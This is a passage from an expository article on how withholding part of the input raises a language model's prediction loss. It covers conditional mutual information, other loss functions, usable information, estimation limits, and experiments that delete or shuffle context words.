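Domain names raised accuracy as much as 50% more data did, but they did not lower the perplexity. Gao and colleagues do not state whether the held-out texts included their domain names. If the names were missing, both models in the first two rows predicted without Z, so the difference between their losses does not measure the effect of hiding it. If the names were included, the model with more information had a slightly higher loss, which could not happen with ideal predictors.

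These perplexities are also too coarse to show the ideal cost. English Wikipedia, the most common source in the collection, supplies 0.256% of the documents. Hiding the source of a Wikipedia article can therefore add at most −log 0.00256 = 8.6 bits to the ideal loss over the whole article, or about 0.002 bits per token for a 4,096-token article. The smallest perplexity difference the table can show, 0.1, corresponds to 0.011 bits per token.

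Training speed matters more here than rounding. The 80 billion extra tokens lowered the standard model's loss by about 0.03 bits per token, so after 160 billion tokens the model was still at least that far above its minimum. That gap is roughly fifteen times the most that hiding the source of such a Wikipedia article could add to the loss. If a label makes training slightly faster or slower, the loss curves of two unfinished models can differ by far more than their minimum losses do. A lower curve during training is therefore not evidence that the minimum loss is lower by the same amount, and two curves that look identical do not rule out a small difference in minimum loss.

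Gao and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the domain names matters by replacing each name with a random string. The average accuracy was again 56.7%. A name and its string give an ideal predictor the same information, so hiding either one raises its loss by the same amount. But a network can't copy readable words from a random string, so copying doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. Gao and colleagues conclude that the names help by grouping documents from the same source.

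The final stretch of plain text was necessary. A model that saw domain names throughout training averaged only 50.3% accuracy when tested without them, more than five points below the standard model. That model never learned to predict without Z, so the drop is not the increase in loss that the identity gives for hiding Z.

To estimate the ideal increase in loss from hiding the label, one would train a model with labels and a model without them until their losses had almost stopped falling, then measure the difference in loss at every position in the same documents. The total difference per document should not exceed H(Z) on average. If it did, the model without labels would still be above its minimum loss.

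Developers already use such labels in much larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters from the company StepFun. Its developers put a short description before each training text, with the type of content, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict the description as well as the text. The lowest total loss in that phase is

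H(Z) + H(Y₁…Yₙ | Z) = H(Y₁…Yₙ) + H(Z | Y₁…Yₙ)

The right side is never smaller than H(Y₁…Yₙ), the minimum for the text alone, so predicting the description adds at least as much loss as the description later removes. The developers then excluded the description from the loss but left it in the input, after which it could lower the measured loss by up to I(Y₁…Yₙ; Z) per document. They argue that descriptions make the next token easier to predict, but they report no comparison with a model trained without them.

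## What the cost in bits says about other measures of performance

In the experiments with document labels, benchmark accuracy and log loss often changed independently. Unfinished training explains part of this, but the two can also diverge for ideal predictors. Hiding a variable can raise log loss by many bits without affecting the number of right answers, or raise it by very little and still matter a great deal for a particular task.

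### The cost under any loss function

The cost of hiding Z can be defined for any loss function as the rise in the lowest expected loss. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) defined the information in an experiment as the expected fall in the experimenter's uncertainty. He wrote that the right measure of uncertainty would typically depend on how the experimenter wants to use the knowledge. If the experimenter faces a decision with known losses, those losses determine the measure. Jiao and colleagues note that the statistician Philip Dawid later arrived at an equivalent definition.

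Simeone works out the uncertainty for three common losses. For log loss it is the Shannon entropy. If the predictor must name one token and a mistake costs 1, it is the error rate of the best guess. If the predictor outputs a number and pays the squared error, it is the variance. In the running example, the three losses give these costs:

| Loss | Without the coin | With the coin | Cost of hiding the coin |
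|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Error rate | 18% | 10% | 8 points |
| Squared error, tokens read as the numbers 0 and 1 | 0.148 | 0.090 | 0.058 |

Only the first of these is Shannon's conditional mutual information. The other two share some of its properties. For example, they are never negative, and the costs of hiding several variables one after another add up to the cost of hiding them all together.

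### A requirement that singles out log loss

Jiao and colleagues prove that, with three or more possible outcomes, the cost must be mutual information if it meets a single requirement. Suppose the next token is "sofa", "couch" or "chair", and the only input is Z, a fair coin flip. Writers mention a chair with probability 0.4 for one value of Z and 0.8 for the other. Otherwise, they choose between "sofa" and "couch" with equal probability, whatever Z is.

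Someone who wants to infer Z from the token loses nothing if "sofa" and "couch" are merged into one outcome. The requirement, which Jiao and colleagues call the Data Processing Axiom, is that a merge of this kind must not make Z more valuable for prediction. One can also undo the merge, by flipping a coin to choose between the two words, so the cost of hiding Z has to be the same before and after. Of the three losses below, only log loss passes:

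| Loss | Cost with three words | Cost after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (bits) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Error rate | 0 | 10 points |
| Squared error of the probabilities, summed over words | 0.06 | 0.08 |

With three words, the best guess is always "chair", because neither "sofa" nor "couch" ever has a probability above 0.3. After the merge, "sofa or couch" has a probability of 0.6 for one value of Z, so knowing Z changes the best guess.

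The theorem is that if the requirement holds for every joint distribution, the cost of hiding Z is a constant times I(Y; Z), or a constant times I(Y; Z | X) if the predictor also has X. The constant sets the unit, such as bits or nats.

The proof treats the lowest expected loss as a function of the outcome probabilities. Renaming the tokens loses no information, so the function must be symmetric in their probabilities, apart from linear terms that cancel in every cost. Merging two tokens then forces the function to split into one part for the pair's total probability and another for how that total divides between the two. Because this must hold for every pair, the function must satisfy an equation whose only solutions are multiples of the entropy, again apart from linear terms.

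The argument fails when there are only two outcomes. Merging them would leave nothing to predict, so the only requirement left is that swapping their names must not matter. Many losses satisfy this, including the error rate and the squared error. The theorem therefore does not single out any of the three costs in the running example, where the token is 0 or 1. A language model's vocabulary is far larger, so this exception rarely matters for text.

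Simeone cites a separate result that also requires more than two outcomes. Log loss is the only loss, up to scaling and an added constant, that depends only on the probability given to the token that occurred and for which reporting the true probabilities is always optimal. If the loss were 1 − q(y), for example, the predictor would do best to put all its probability on the most likely token.

Neither theorem proves that log loss is what a user should care about. A typist paid only for the exact word has good reason to reject the Data Processing Axiom, because merging "sofa" and "couch" makes the job easier. The axiom is more attractive when nobody has decided what the predictions are for.

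### Betting and time series

In repeated betting, the cost in bits is the growth rate a bettor loses when the variable is hidden. Suppose a bettor divides all their money between the two possible tokens in the running example, and the stake on the right one pays double. If the bettor stakes a fraction q(y) on the token y that occurs, their money is multiplied by 2q(y), and the base-2 logarithm of this factor is 1 minus the log loss. With the clue alone, the best achievable growth is 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits per bet, or about 25%. With both the clue and the coin, it is 0.531 bits, or about 45%. The difference is the 0.211-bit cost of hiding the coin, and over ten bets it typically makes the bettor who sees both about 4.3 times as rich as the one who sees only the clue.

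Side information often arrives gradually. The gain in growth is then a sum of conditional mutual informations, called directed information. Each bet adds one term, which is the mutual information between its outcome and the side information received so far, given the past outcomes. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (2008) derives this sum as the gain in the highest achievable growth of capital for bets on a sequence of races. Permuter, Kim and Weissman (2009), in *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing*, show that in a stock market directed information is only an upper limit on the gain. An investor can buy only the stocks on offer and may have no way to use what they know. If all the stocks always rise and fall together, for example, a forecast of the next move does not help the investor choose between them.

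The same quantity measures how much one time series helps to predict another. Let Y be the next value of a series, X its own past and Z the past of a second series. The cost of hiding Z is then the transfer entropy from the second series to the first, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber proposed in 2000. Jiao and colleagues identify it with directed information and connect it to the economist Clive Granger's test of causality, which asks whether predictions get worse without the second series. (A positive value does not prove causation in the everyday sense, since an unobserved third factor may drive both series.)

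### Log loss can rise while accuracy stays the same

Suppose Y is 1 with probability 0.6 when Z = 0 and with probability 0.9 when Z = 1. Z is a fair coin flip, and the predictor has no other useful inputs. Without Z, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.75, so

cost of hiding Z = H₂(0.75) − ½ · H₂(0.6) − ½ · H₂(0.9) = 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits

The best guess is 1 whatever Z is, so it is right 75% of the time with or without Z. Hiding Z changes only the probability the predictor should assign to 1.

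Mutual information is symmetric in Y and Z, but the gain in accuracy depends on which variable is guessed. Knowing Y raises the accuracy of guessing Z from 50% to 65%, while knowing Z improves guesses of Y by a different amount.

Confidence matters when the predictor may decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and no answer scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds 0.8. Without Z, the predictor should never answer, so it scores 0. With Z, it should answer whenever Z = 1, which earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average. Since Z = 1 half the time, its overall average is 0.25.

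Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023) prove in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* that dropping information leaves the minimum expected loss unchanged under every loss function exactly when the target is conditionally independent of the dropped information given what remains. A positive cost in bits therefore guarantees that hiding Z raises the minimum expected loss under some loss function, though it may not be one that anybody uses.

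A smaller cost in bits can also go with a larger drop in accuracy. In the earlier example where Z moves a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.56 or 0.44, hiding Z raises the prediction loss by only 0.0104 bits, but the accuracy of the best guess falls from 56% to 50%. That increase in loss is about a ninth of the one in the previous example, where accuracy did not change.

### Limits on the damage

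The cost in bits does limit how much worse other measures can become. Beraha, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Selection via Mutual Information*, prove two such limits for ideal predictors:

rise in squared error ≤ 2B² · cost in nats

rise in error rate ≤ √(2 · cost in nats)

Here B is the largest absolute value that Y can take, and multiplying a cost in bits by 0.693 converts it to nats. Both proofs use Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in the predictions. The squared error depends on the square of that change, so its limit has no square root.

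Györfi and colleagues prove a limit for a much broader class of losses. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, their theorem gives

rise in expected loss ≤ M · √(cost in nats / 2)

For the error rate, M is 1, and the limit is half the one that Beraha and colleagues give. The smaller limit holds because the ideal accuracy is the average probability of the most likely token. Learning Z cannot raise that probability by more than the total variation distance between the predictions with and without Z, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance.

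The table compares the limits with the actual increases. Subtracting ½ from both values of Y does not change the squared error, so we can take B to be ½.

| Example | Cost (bits) | Rise in error rate | Limit | Rise in squared error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.211 | 8 points | 27 points | 0.0576 | 0.0732 |
| Probability 0.6 or 0.9 | 0.091 | 0 | 18 points | 0.0225 | 0.0316 |
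| Probability 0.44 or 0.56 | 0.0104 | 6 points | 6 points | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |

The last row reaches both limits, to the precision shown, so neither formula can be improved by a constant factor. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) looks for tighter limits of a different form by replacing mutual information with related quantities that have an adjustable parameter. In its numerical examples, some settings of the parameter give tighter limits than mutual information does.

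Beraha and colleagues use their limits to decide how many inputs a predictor can do without. Their procedure repeatedly removes the input with the smallest conditional mutual information given those that remain, adds that amount to a running total, and stops when the total reaches a threshold. To guarantee that the error rate rises by no more than 5 percentage points, the total must stay below 0.0018 bits, or 0.0072 bits with the smaller limit.

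These guarantees fail for predictors that cannot fully use the remaining inputs. Beraha and colleagues give the example of a target equal to a weighted sum of two inputs, a number and its exponential. Either input determines the other, so an ideal predictor needs only one, but a linear model needs both because it cannot compute an exponential or a logarithm.

### Rare contexts and particular tasks

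Suppose one token out of a thousand in a collection of council reports gives the result of a vote, Z. The two possible results are equally likely, and nothing else in the text reveals which one occurred. Hiding Z adds 1 bit of prediction loss on that token and none on the other 999, so the average loss rises by 0.001 bits per token. The overall error rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points, but accuracy in predicting the result of the vote falls from 100% to 50%.

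Some mistakes also matter more than others. If misreporting the vote is a thousand times as bad as an ordinary mistake, hiding Z can raise the expected harm per token by as much as half that of an ordinary mistake, while the prediction loss still rises by 0.001 bits.

An average cost does limit how common such contexts can be. The cost is never negative in any context, so an average of 0.001 bits means that at most one context in a thousand can have a cost of 1 bit or more. The same reasoning applies to a task. If a task's contexts make up a fraction w of the population, the average cost within the task is at most the overall cost divided by w. This assumes that the task draws those contexts in the same proportions as the population does. For an overall cost of 0.001 bits, the limits are:

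| Share of contexts that belong to the task | Highest possible cost within the task (bits) | Limit on the rise in the task's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 1.9 points |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 5.9 points |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 19 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 59 points |

The vote question belongs in the last row, and its error rate rises by 50 percentage points. A small average increase in log loss is therefore good evidence that hiding Z does little harm to a task that makes up much of the text, but weak evidence about a specialised task. Accuracy on a test made up of only rare questions can drop a lot even when the average log loss on ordinary text barely changes.

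A large increase in prediction loss doesn't prove harm to a given task either. Hiding a writer's nationality may add many bits of loss across a collection of essays, because the predictor can't use it to predict spellings, without affecting the predictor's ability to continue a calculation.

If the cost is exactly zero, hiding the variable does not worsen an ideal predictor's performance on any task built from contexts that occur in the population, whatever the loss function.

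## What trained models lose when part of the input is withheld

Because a trained model is not an ideal predictor, hiding a variable can raise its loss by more or less than the conditional mutual information, or even lower it. The change depends on how far the loss is above its minimum in each case, with the variable and without it.

### The measured difference between two models

Suppose one model receives X and another receives both X and Z. Let D₀ be the error of the model without Z, meaning the expected KL divergence from the true distribution p(y | x) to its predictions. Let D₁ be the same error for the model with Z, measured from p(y | x, z). Each model's expected loss is the minimum for its inputs plus its error:

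loss without Z = H(Y | X) + D₀

loss with Z = H(Y | X, Z) + D₁

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured difference = I(Y; Z | X) + D₀ − D₁

Gadgil and colleagues derive this formula for their feature-selection system.

In the running example, the ideal predictor without the coin gives a probability of 0.82 to the token that matches the clue. With the coin, it gives 0.9 to the token that matches the coin. The table shows what one would measure if either model used a different probability:

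| Probability without the coin | Probability with the coin | D₀ (bits) | D₁ (bits) | Measured difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.211 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.254 |
| 0.82 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| 0.82 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.003 |
| 0.82 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.326 | −0.115 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.201 |

A model that is given the coin but predicts from it too confidently, with a probability of 0.99, does hardly better than an ideal predictor without the coin. In the last row, both models are wrong, but their errors nearly cancel, so the measured difference in loss is close to the true conditional mutual information. A plausible difference is therefore not evidence that the models are good.

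A negative result is more informative. The ideal cost and D₀ can't be negative, so if the model with Z has the higher loss, D₁ must be at least as large as the gap. In the fifth row, we can tell from the measurement alone that the model with the coin is at least 0.115 bits above its minimum.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that leaves out errors from imperfect training and keeps those that even the best model of a given kind would make. One chooses a class V of predictors, such as all linear models or all possible settings of a particular neural network. Then

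H_V(Y | X) = lowest expected log loss of any predictor in V that receives X

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest loss in the class without any input. The second quantity is the usable information from X to Y. If V contains every possible predictor, it equals the mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed spread of errors, it is the amount of variance that the best regression explains.

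The definition requires that, for every distribution some member of V can output, V also contains a member that ignores its input and always outputs that distribution. This condition ensures that usable information is never negative. Neural networks usually meet it, since setting some weights to zero disconnects the input.

Usable information is written with an arrow because, unlike mutual information, it is not symmetric. Some functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse.

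Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the definition to several inputs:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, Z)

The cost of hiding Z for a class of predictors follows the same formula as the measured difference, with D₀ and D₁ now the errors of the best predictors in the class. It can therefore be larger or smaller than I(Y; Z | X). For example, if Y is the exclusive-or of two coin flips, hiding one flip raises an ideal predictor's loss by 1 bit. The cost is zero for logistic regressions that receive the flips as separate inputs, because they can do no better than 50/50 even with both.

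Hewitt and colleagues used the conditional form to find where a language model stores grammatical information. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of a word, such as its part of speech, from one layer's activations. Earlier researchers had compared a probe on a layer with a probe on the model's initial word vectors, which penalizes the layer for losing any information that the word vectors contain. Hewitt and colleagues instead compared a probe given both the word vector and the layer's activations with a probe given the word vector alone.

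For the model ELMo, the older method gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer above the word vectors and 0.16 bits in the next. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20 bits, halving the gap between the layers. In a larger model, RoBERTa, the conditional method showed that only the part-of-speech information already available from the word vectors fades in the deeper layers, whereas the older method suggested that part-of-speech information itself fades. Researchers still use the conditional quantity, for example to compare the internal representations of different networks in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026).

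### Passwords and encrypted messages

An input can be useless in practice even if it is highly informative in principle. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) gives the example of a text that states a user's hashed password and then continues with "The user's password is". A hash function turns a password into a string of characters, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover the password from that string.

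Suppose the password is random, with 80 bits of entropy, and no two possible passwords have the same hash. An ideal predictor can hash every possible password until one matches, so hiding the hash raises its total loss on the password's tokens by 80 bits. A real model can't feasibly do this search, which could take up to 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) attempts. It predicts equally badly with and without the hash, so hiding the hash doesn't change its loss. In the formula, the model's 80-bit error with the hash, D₁, cancels the ideal predictor's 80-bit increase.

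Conversely, hiding a variable can greatly increase a real model's loss without changing an ideal predictor's. Xu and colleagues discuss messages encrypted with RSA, which uses a public encryption key. Let X be an encrypted message and Z its plain text. An ideal predictor doesn't need Z, because it can encrypt every possible message until one matches X. Now let the next token be the answer to a yes-or-no question about the message, with both answers equally likely. A real model has a loss of 1 bit without Z and close to zero with it. The entire measured difference is D₀, the error of the model without Z.

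Less extreme cases are common in ordinary text. The moves of a chess game determine the position on the board, so also stating the position does not help an ideal predictor, though it may considerably help a small model that loses track after thirty moves.

Mutual information cannot measure this kind of help, because processing data by a fixed rule never adds Shannon information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats this as a shortcoming of Shannon's theory for machine learning and proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The measure excludes anything that looks random to such an observer, such as the output of a good pseudorandom number generator.

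The difference between an ideal predictor and one with limited computation also affects privacy. Encrypting a fact protects it only while limited predictors lack the computation to break the code, although an ideal predictor could still infer it.

### Estimating the cost from data

The natural way to estimate how much hiding Z increases the loss is to train one model with Z and one without, then subtract their losses. The blog post *Conditional mutual information is just log-loss gain* (2026) describes measuring the losses on the training texts as the main mistake in using this method.

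A model's loss on its training texts underestimates its loss on new texts, because training also fits chance patterns in the training texts. The underestimate is usually larger for the model with Z, which has an extra input for fitting those patterns, so subtracting the two losses overstates how much hiding Z raises the loss. Suppose the coin in the running example is replaced with a random serial number, different for every text. A model could memorise which token follows each number and reach a loss of zero on the training texts. Hiding the number would then appear to raise the loss by 0.680 bits, which is all the uncertainty that remains once the clue is known. On new texts the numbers are unfamiliar, and the true increase is zero.

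Setting some texts aside for testing solves the problem, but those texts can then no longer help to train the models. Cross-fitting avoids the waste. One splits the texts into, say, five parts. For each part, one trains both models on the other four and records the difference in loss on every text in the part left out. The estimate is the average of all these differences. Every text contributes to it, but no loss comes from a model that trained on the same text. (Tokens from one document should stay in the same part, because they share its topic and wording.)

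The post tests the method in a simulation where the answer is known. X and Z are normally distributed, and Y is 1 with a probability that rises with their sum. The correlation between X and Z increases in steps from zero to 0.95. At each step, two sets of decision trees were trained on 8,000 examples with five-fold cross-fitting. With no correlation, the true increase in loss from hiding Z is 0.084 nats (0.121 bits), and the estimate matched it to three decimal places. As the correlation grew, the true value and the estimate both fell towards zero and stayed within about one standard error of each other.

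Over the same range, Z alone became a better predictor of Y, with its AUC rising from 0.71 to 0.85. AUC is the probability that a random case with Y = 1 has a higher value of Z than a random case with Y = 0. It rose because Z increasingly duplicated X, which is also why hiding Z came to matter less.

This test was easy because it had only two inputs and they were smoothly related to Y, so both models could come close to their minimum losses. Cross-fitting removes the bias from reusing training texts, but it does not reduce the errors D₀ and D₁. For language models, these can be much larger than the increase in minimum loss one is trying to measure.

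### What no estimate can guarantee

Even with unlimited computing power, a finite sample limits how much mutual information one can prove two variables share. Suppose a method takes N independent samples of the two variables and returns a number that, with 99% probability, is no higher than their true mutual information, whatever their distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that if N is at least 50, any such method will return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. For a million samples, this limit is about 47 bits.

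The size of a sample limits how much entropy it can prove, for a reason similar to the birthday paradox. If a million sampled values are all different, the source may have infinitely many possible values or only a few trillion, because a million draws from a few trillion values would also usually contain few or no repeats. The sample therefore cannot prove that the entropy is higher than a few trillion values allow. It cannot prove that the mutual information is higher than that either, because mutual information never exceeds entropy.

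This limit hardly matters for a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a variable can carry at most 16.6 bits about the next token, and the limit is already 18.5 bits with 50 samples. The limit matters more for longer stretches of text, because the early chapters of a novel could carry hundreds of bits about the later ones, and no method of this kind could confirm that from a realistic number of novels.

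McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating mutual information as the difference between two cross-entropy losses. Each loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. They argue that it can still be a good estimate, though without a guarantee.

Determining whether the cost is exactly zero is even harder. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test exists if X is continuous. If a test reports a dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which Y and Z are conditionally independent given X, then it also detects any real dependence at most 5% of the time. This is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time.

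A real number has infinitely many digits, so the distant digits of X could encode Z by a rule that nobody knows. Hiding Z would then not raise the prediction loss, because X determines Z. But a finite sample would look the same if the distant digits were random and hiding Z did raise the loss. By the same argument, no method can guarantee a positive lower bound on I(Y; Z | X) in this setting, because it would also serve as a test of whether hiding Z raises the loss.

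Testing whether Y and Z are related is much easier without conditioning on X. One can shuffle the values of Z among the examples and check whether the relationship with Y gets weaker. When the test conditions on X, shuffling also destroys the relationship between X and Z, so one would have to shuffle only among examples with the same X. This works if X has few possible values, a case that Shah and Peters note their theorem does not cover. Text is also discrete, but a context of several hundred tokens almost never occurs twice, so in practice there are no examples with the same X to shuffle among.

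Any conclusion about real text therefore depends on assumptions about which rules are plausible. Usable information makes these assumptions explicit by counting only rules that some predictor in V can apply. Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can be estimated reliably if V is not too flexible. Their bound on the error is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. The bound may be too loose to help much for a large neural network, which can fit almost any noise in its training data.

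### Withholding words from Wikipedia articles

O'Connor and Andreas applied the idea of usable information to language models by training a separate model for each kind of information they withheld. They trained every model from scratch, using the GPT-2 architecture, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words.

One model predicted text from up to 512 tokens of context. Another also received the 512 tokens before that. The rest received those extra 512 tokens in an altered form, for example in random order or with some of the words deleted. The score compares losses on held-out articles:

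share of usable information removed = (loss with altered text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the extra text − loss with intact text)

A score of 0% means that the alteration did no harm, and 100% means that the altered text was as bad as none. O'Connor and Andreas report mid-range scores for the 256 tokens directly after the altered text and long-range scores for the next 256:

| Alteration of the extra 512 tokens | Removed, mid-range | Removed, long-range |
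|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Use earlier text from the same article instead | 55% | 69% |

Word order matters even far from the predicted token, but most of the benefit comes from which words are near each other. Shuffling within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet it removed only 14% of the mid-range information. The last row shows that distant context does more than reveal the topic, because earlier text from the same article usually shares its topic.

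Deleting words did less damage than one might expect. Keeping only the nouns removed 20% of the mid-range information, and keeping nouns and verbs removed 13%. (The paper's abstract gives less than 15% for nouns alone, which conflicts with the 20% in its results.) At long range, predictions were better with only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs than with the intact text.

An ideal predictor could not do worse with the intact text, since it could delete the other words itself. The model given the intact text must therefore have been further from ideal. O'Connor and Andreas suspect overfitting, because the model's perplexity was about 11% higher on new articles than on its training articles, a gap of 0.15 bits per token. They report that lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only roughly 4%, or 0.06 bits per token. The models' imperfections were probably larger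 than the whole effect under study, so small differences between the scores may reflect nothing about English.

Another experiment tested whether the improvement from deleting words could be increased by filling the freed space with nouns and verbs from further back. Usable information rose by 0.2% at mid-range and fell by 0.6% at long range. This fits the explanation that the deletions helped by giving the model less to overfit.

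### Removing information only at test time

Training one model on intact text and removing information only at test time takes much less compute. D₀ is then the model's error on a kind of input it may never have seen, so the measured difference includes both the effect of the lost information and the effect of unfamiliar input. For example, the model described earlier that was trained with website names did badly without them.

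O'Connor and Andreas repeated several of their experiments with a model trained on intact text, except that they sometimes replaced part of the extra context with blanks during training so that the model would be familiar with them. Mild changes in word order still had small effects. Deleting whole classes of words, which had removed little usable information when the model was retrained on the altered text, now raised the loss considerably. The remaining words carried the same information in both experiments, so the additional loss came from the model's inability to use that information in the altered text.

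Removal at test time can also make a variable seem less valuable than it is, if the model never learned to use it.

The results also depend on the training data. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) compares models trained on natural English with models trained on altered versions, in some of which function words such as "the" and "of" were less reliable signs of sentence structure. Deleting the function words at test time hurt the models trained on natural English most. Hiding the words but keeping their places did less harm, so part of the damage from deletion seems to come from shifting the positions of the other words.

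A compromise is to hide inputs at random during training. Gadgil and colleagues train a single classifier on many random subsets of the inputs, with missing values set to zero and, optionally, a list of which are missing. Because the classifier is trained both with and without Z, one can subtract the two losses without training a second model. But one network has to learn many prediction problems, and may solve some of them less well than a specialised network would.

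### Newer and larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated the retraining experiment for individual kinds of words on a large modern model. The original needed roughly 100 training runs, which would be extremely expensive at that scale. Researchers who study large models mostly remove information at test time instead.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on questions with all nouns removed. In each question, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured accuracy instead of log loss, but their results show how much unfamiliar input can affect a model's answers. On MNLI, a standard set of such questions, GPT-4o gave its most frequent answer 38% of the time with intact sentences and 65% of the time without nouns.

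To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score over all questions before picking the highest-scoring answer. GPT-4o's loss of accuracy then shrank from 28.2 to 20.9 points, so about a quarter of the apparent damage was a general drift towards one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance performance after the removal without the correction, and 49% with it. The correction removes only a constant preference for an answer, so the remaining drop may still include other effects of unfamiliar input.

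Their results also illustrate why the added prediction loss depends on the inputs that remain. In MNLI, a word like "not" in the second sentence often signals contradiction, whatever the first sentence is. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used other language models and human checkers to write new questions with and without such hints. Without nouns, the eight models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the questions with hints and 37–57% on those without. When only nouns and verbs remained, "not" disappeared too, and the seven models tested this way kept less on the questions with hints (42–59%) than on those without (62–74%).

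*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) comes closer to the original measurements because it uses models' predicted probabilities. It compares how well Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B predict 30-token passages when up to 1,024 tokens of earlier text are in their original order and when they are in random order. Neither model had additional training on shuffled text, so the comparison may overstate how much information the order carries.

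Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, trained small GPT-2 models with different context lengths on between 200 and 750 million tokens of web text. For each amount of data there was a best context length, and models with contexts longer than that had a higher loss on new text. If Z is the text beyond the best length, hiding Z lowered the measured loss, although it cannot lower the average loss of an ideal predictor.

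Shi and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into the ideal minimum and the model's error, as in the formula above. A longer context lowers the minimum but makes the true distribution harder to learn. With more training data, the errors were smaller and the best context length increased. The measured value of distant text therefore depends on the amount of training data, even though the ideal value does not.

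Training with more information can also make a model worse at predicting without it. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books, changing only the context length. They then tested all the models on the same benchmark texts, with no additional context. The loss was lowest for models trained with about 8,192 tokens of context and rose again for longer ones. Since the test inputs were the same, the increase comes from the models' errors, not from information hidden at test time. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute it to models storing less knowledge in their weights when the context supplies it.

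Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the relevance of the context instead of its length. They fine-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in fields such as law and health. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were from the question's field. Training with more documents from that field raised accuracy when supporting documents were available at test time and lowered it when there were none. All the models were tested on the same questions and documents, so hiding the documents would have raised an ideal predictor's loss by the same amount each time. The drop in accuracy grew only because training had made the models more dependent on the documents.
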